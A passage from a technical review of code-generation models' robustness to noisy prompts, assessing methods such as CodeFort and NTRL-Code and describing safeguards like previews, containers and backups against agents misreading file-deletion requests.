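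More seriously, the experiment included only problems the model had already failed, so rewording could fix a program but never break one. In the tests of Copilot by Mastropaolo and colleagues, rewording fixed some programs and broke others, and an experiment limited to the failures would have counted only the gains. A fair test of the rules would also apply them to problems the model already solves and compare them with rewording that follows no special rules.

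All four searches produced a version of a rule that replaces required function names with neutral ones. This is harmless in problems where the program reads input and prints output, as in APPS, but it would break HumanEval problems. The version in the paper makes an exception for names that an online judge requires, but the rewriting model has to detect when the exception applies.

So rewording a prompt makes most sense after tests have rejected the first program. Rewording every prompt could lower the pass rate, as automatic clarifications did for GPT-4o in the study by Thureck and colleagues.

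Another approach is to leave the request unchanged and have the model plan first. In *MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2026), the model breaks the task into a plan with up to three levels, from main steps to details such as how to handle an empty list. It gives each step a purpose, a reason and a method, and shortens these for simple steps. It then writes the code from the plan.

Pan and Zhang tested this with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on eight benchmarks and reported pass@1 scores from 58.1% to 95.1%. The average improvement over six other prompting methods ranged from 0.03% to 32.85%, so at least one of those methods did almost as well. The benchmarks used ordinary prompts, so these results don't show whether a plan also helps with typos. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, writing pseudocode first made small models less stable when prompts contained typos. But a plan gives the user something short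 to check before the model writes the code.

### Training on noisy examples

Training can make a model more robust without adding a step to each request. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ReCode's changes to alter up to a quarter of the examples in a set of real code, then trained three CodeGen models on the altered and original versions together.

Ordinary training on code with typos would also teach a model to write typos. CodeFort avoids this by excluding the misspelled tokens from the training loss but keeping them in the input, so the model learns to predict the correct code that follows them. CodeFort also trains the model to give the same next-token probabilities after the noisy version as after the clean one.

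The table shows the results for the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, on HumanEval and MBPP together. The last column is a worst-case pass rate over ten noisy versions of each description.

| Training | Clean prompts | All ten noisy versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 12.8% |
| More ordinary code | 40.1% | 20.2% |
| CodeFort | 37.9% | 23.1% |

Most of the improvement on noisy descriptions came from further training on ordinary code. Averaged over the three models, the special method beat ordinary training by 3.3 points on noisy descriptions, 0.9 on function names, 5.7 on code layout and 17.9 on code syntax. The rise in the average robust pass rate reported in the abstract, from 14.79 to 21.74, therefore comes mostly from better handling of changes to code syntax, not of noise in the request. On clean prompts, the special method scored two points lower than ordinary training.

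Zhang and colleagues also used ReCode for both training and testing, so their results don't show how the models would handle other kinds of noise. The models they tested are old and much weaker than current ones, which have less to gain from this sort of training.

In *CREME* (2025), Yang and colleagues describe an editing method that uses pairs of clean and noisy prompts to update only the layers most unstable under noise. They warn that changing particular layers directly can disrupt a model's reasoning. The method also needs a clean version of every noisy prompt, which a team with only its users' messages wouldn't have.

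### Learning from noisy requests without answers

Yang and colleagues designed their own method, NTRL-Code, for that situation. It trains a model on noisy prompts without clean versions, reference solutions or tests. Because no correct answer is available, the model has to produce a substitute:

1. The model cleans the noisy prompt, and the length check rejects cleaned versions that differ too much.
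2. It writes 64 programs from the cleaned prompt. Software turns each into a syntax tree, replaces the names with standard placeholders, and groups identical trees.
3. The first program in the largest group becomes the target.
4. The model writes 32 programs from the original noisy prompt. Reinforcement learning then makes programs that resemble the target more likely.

The reward in the last step is

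R = 0.5 × similarity + 0.25 × format + 0.25 × no repetition

The format score is 1 if the response contains a code block and 0 otherwise, and the repetition score penalizes responses that repeat parts of the prompt. Similarity is the average of two measures, one based on edit distance and the other on the share of tokens in common. After training, the model answers noisy prompts directly, so users don't wait for a cleaning step.

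Voting on syntax trees has the advantage of treating programs that differ only in variable names as the same. But it puts a loop and a call to `sum()` in different groups even when both are correct, and a mistake that many programs share can win the vote. When Yang and colleagues checked the targets chosen by voting for HumanEval prompts with typos, 54.3% passed the tests, compared with 44.9% of programs picked at random.

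The reward also measures text, not behaviour. Suppose the target is `return x <= 10`, and similarity counts names, numbers and operators as tokens.

| Program | Correct? | Edit similarity | Shared tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return x < 10` | No, wrong when x is 10 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| `return not x > 10` | Yes | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The wrong program gets the higher reward. In practice, a program's reward is informative but only weakly correlated (0.38) with whether it passed the tests.

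The next table gives the change in pass@1, in percentage points, on prompts with typos. Iterative self-denoising is included for comparison.

| Model | Benchmark | Self-denoising | NTRL-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| | LeetCode-Bench | 0.0 | +3.9 |
| | MBPP | +4.0 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | HumanEval | +4.3 | +5.5 |
| | LeetCode-Bench | +1.1 | +2.2 |
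| | MBPP | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | HumanEval | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| | LeetCode-Bench | +0.5 | +7.2 |
| | MBPP | +0.2 | +2.6 |

NTRL-Code improved every score on prompts with typos, by an average of 3.7 points. The gains were similar for prompts with synonyms (3.5 points) and reworded prompts (3.4 points). When prompts had all three kinds of noise, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score on HumanEval rose from 47.0% to 53.0%. The cleaning step seems to matter, since without it the same model scored 51.2% on prompts with typos, down from 53.0% before training.

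NTRL-Code seems to have made DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B somewhat better at the benchmark problems in general, so these gains don't necessarily mean that the model copes better with noise. On clean prompts, its scores rose by an average of 3.2 points, almost as much as on prompts with typos. On HumanEval, the gap between clean and noisy scores was 11.0 points before training and 11.6 after it.

The model also trained on the same noisy prompts it was later tested on. A team would care more about new requests, but the evidence that training helps with those is weak. After training on reworded HumanEval prompts, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved one more problem when prompts contained typos (88 instead of 87) and three more when they contained synonyms. After training on HumanEval, it solved two or three more of the 180 LeetCode-Bench problems, depending on the type of noise. Differences this small could easily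 be due to chance, although Yang and colleagues call the result robust generalization.

The result also depends heavily on the settings. Of the four sets of reward weights compared on HumanEval typos, only the published one beat the untrained model. Allowing the cleaned prompt's length to change by 60% instead of 50% lowered the score from 55.5% to 51.8%, which is also below the untrained model. The method is meant for teams that have no tasks with tests, but without them a team couldn't tell whether its settings were helping or doing harm.

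Training also takes a lot of computation. It generates about 77,000 programs over 100 steps, with eight prompts per step and 96 programs per prompt. Yang and colleagues used eight H200 graphics processors. They suggest training a second copy of the model in the background while the first serves users. The method works only with models whose parameters a team can change, which excludes closed ones like GPT-5.

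Missing information remains a problem even after training. On 57 prompts with incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous requirements, or several tasks at once, a GPT-5 judge accepted six answers before training and eight after.

### Catching a misreading before a command runs

When a symbol has two plausible meanings, the assistant can ask which one the user intended. For "delete notes.txt~", it could ask, "Do you want to delete `notes.txt`, or the backup file `notes.txt~`?" A standing instruction can tell a model to ask, but this only works if the model detects the ambiguity. Software around the model can enforce a simpler rule, such as requiring confirmation before any command that deletes or overwrites files.

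Confirmation only helps if the user can see what will happen. Suppose someone asks an agent to "delete the .tmp files in this folder ~", and it writes `rm -r *.tmp ~`. A user may overlook the tilde, since it was in the original message. The agent's software can have the shell replace the symbols with real names before it deletes anything:

```sh
printf '%s\n' *.tmp ~
```

This prints:

```text
a.tmp
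b.tmp
/home/ana
```

The last line is hard to miss. The shell has to produce the list, in the same folder and under the same account as the command would use, because a model that misread the tilde may also describe its own command wrongly. Once the user approves, the software should delete the listed items rather than run the pattern again, in case new files have appeared.

Some commands have a dry run, which shows what they would do without doing it. `git clean -n` lists the files Git would remove, and replacing `-delete` with `-print` makes a `find` command list its matches. `rm` has no dry run. Its `-i` option asks before removing each file, but a later `-f` cancels that, and models often write `rm -rf`.

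All these checks take up the user's time. If an assistant asks about every command, people will start approving without reading, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo.

### Limiting the damage

Even rare mistakes become likely over many requests. If an agent misreads one in a thousand deletion requests, and its mistakes are independent, a team that makes a thousand such requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong deletion. The measures below work even when neither the model nor the user notices a problem.

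| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A container that can see only the project folder | The user's home directory and other projects | Everything in the project folder |
| A separate account with few permissions | Files in folders that the account can't change | Anything the account can change, including remote services it can log in to |
| Moving files to a trash folder instead of deleting them | Files that the agent removes through this tool | Files it overwrites, or deletes with another command |
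| A snapshot before each risky command | The state of the files at that moment | Emails, payments and changes on other computers |

On Unix systems, whether an account can delete a file depends mainly on the account's permissions for the folder containing it, so marking the file as read-only doesn't stop `rm -f` from deleting it. The standard Linux version of `rm` refuses to delete the root directory by default, but it will delete a home directory.

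Version control isn't a full backup, because it can't restore files that nobody added to it, such as local settings and data. The agent shouldn't be able to change the backups, or one wrong command could delete both the files and their backups.

### A procedure for a team

A team can combine these checks in a short trial before it adopts a model:

1. **Collect tasks.** Choose a few hundred coding requests from the team's own work, with tests, and add at least 300 different requests that delete or move files. Remove any that a colleague finds ambiguous.
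2. **Make three versions of each.** Use a clean one, one with the kind of noise the team actually produces, and one with a harmless edit of similar size.
3. **Run every version about ten times** with the settings the team will use. Run the file commands in a disposable environment and compare the files that remain.
4. **Test any cleaner or rewriter separately**, on clean prompts as well as noisy ones, and check that names, paths and numbers come through unchanged.
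5. **Test the safeguards.** Run a harmful command on purpose inside the container, then restore the files from a backup.

The team should decide beforehand which results will stop it:

- **The loss from noise could be too large.** Suppose the limit is three points. A measured loss of one point with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 2 is acceptable. An interval from −3 to 5 isn't, even though the loss is not statistically significant, because the trial was too small to rule out a serious one.
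- **A command changes files outside the request.** One case is enough to rule out running commands without approval, whether or not the noise caused it. No cases in 300 independent requests still leaves room for a true rate of about 1%.
- **A cleaner changes a protected name or lowers the clean score.** The team should drop the cleaner and can still consider the model.
- **The container lets the harmful command through, or the backup doesn't restore.** The agent shouldn't have access to real files until someone has fixed this.

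A new model version, system prompt or set of tools can change any of these results, so the trial is worth repeating whenever one of them changes.
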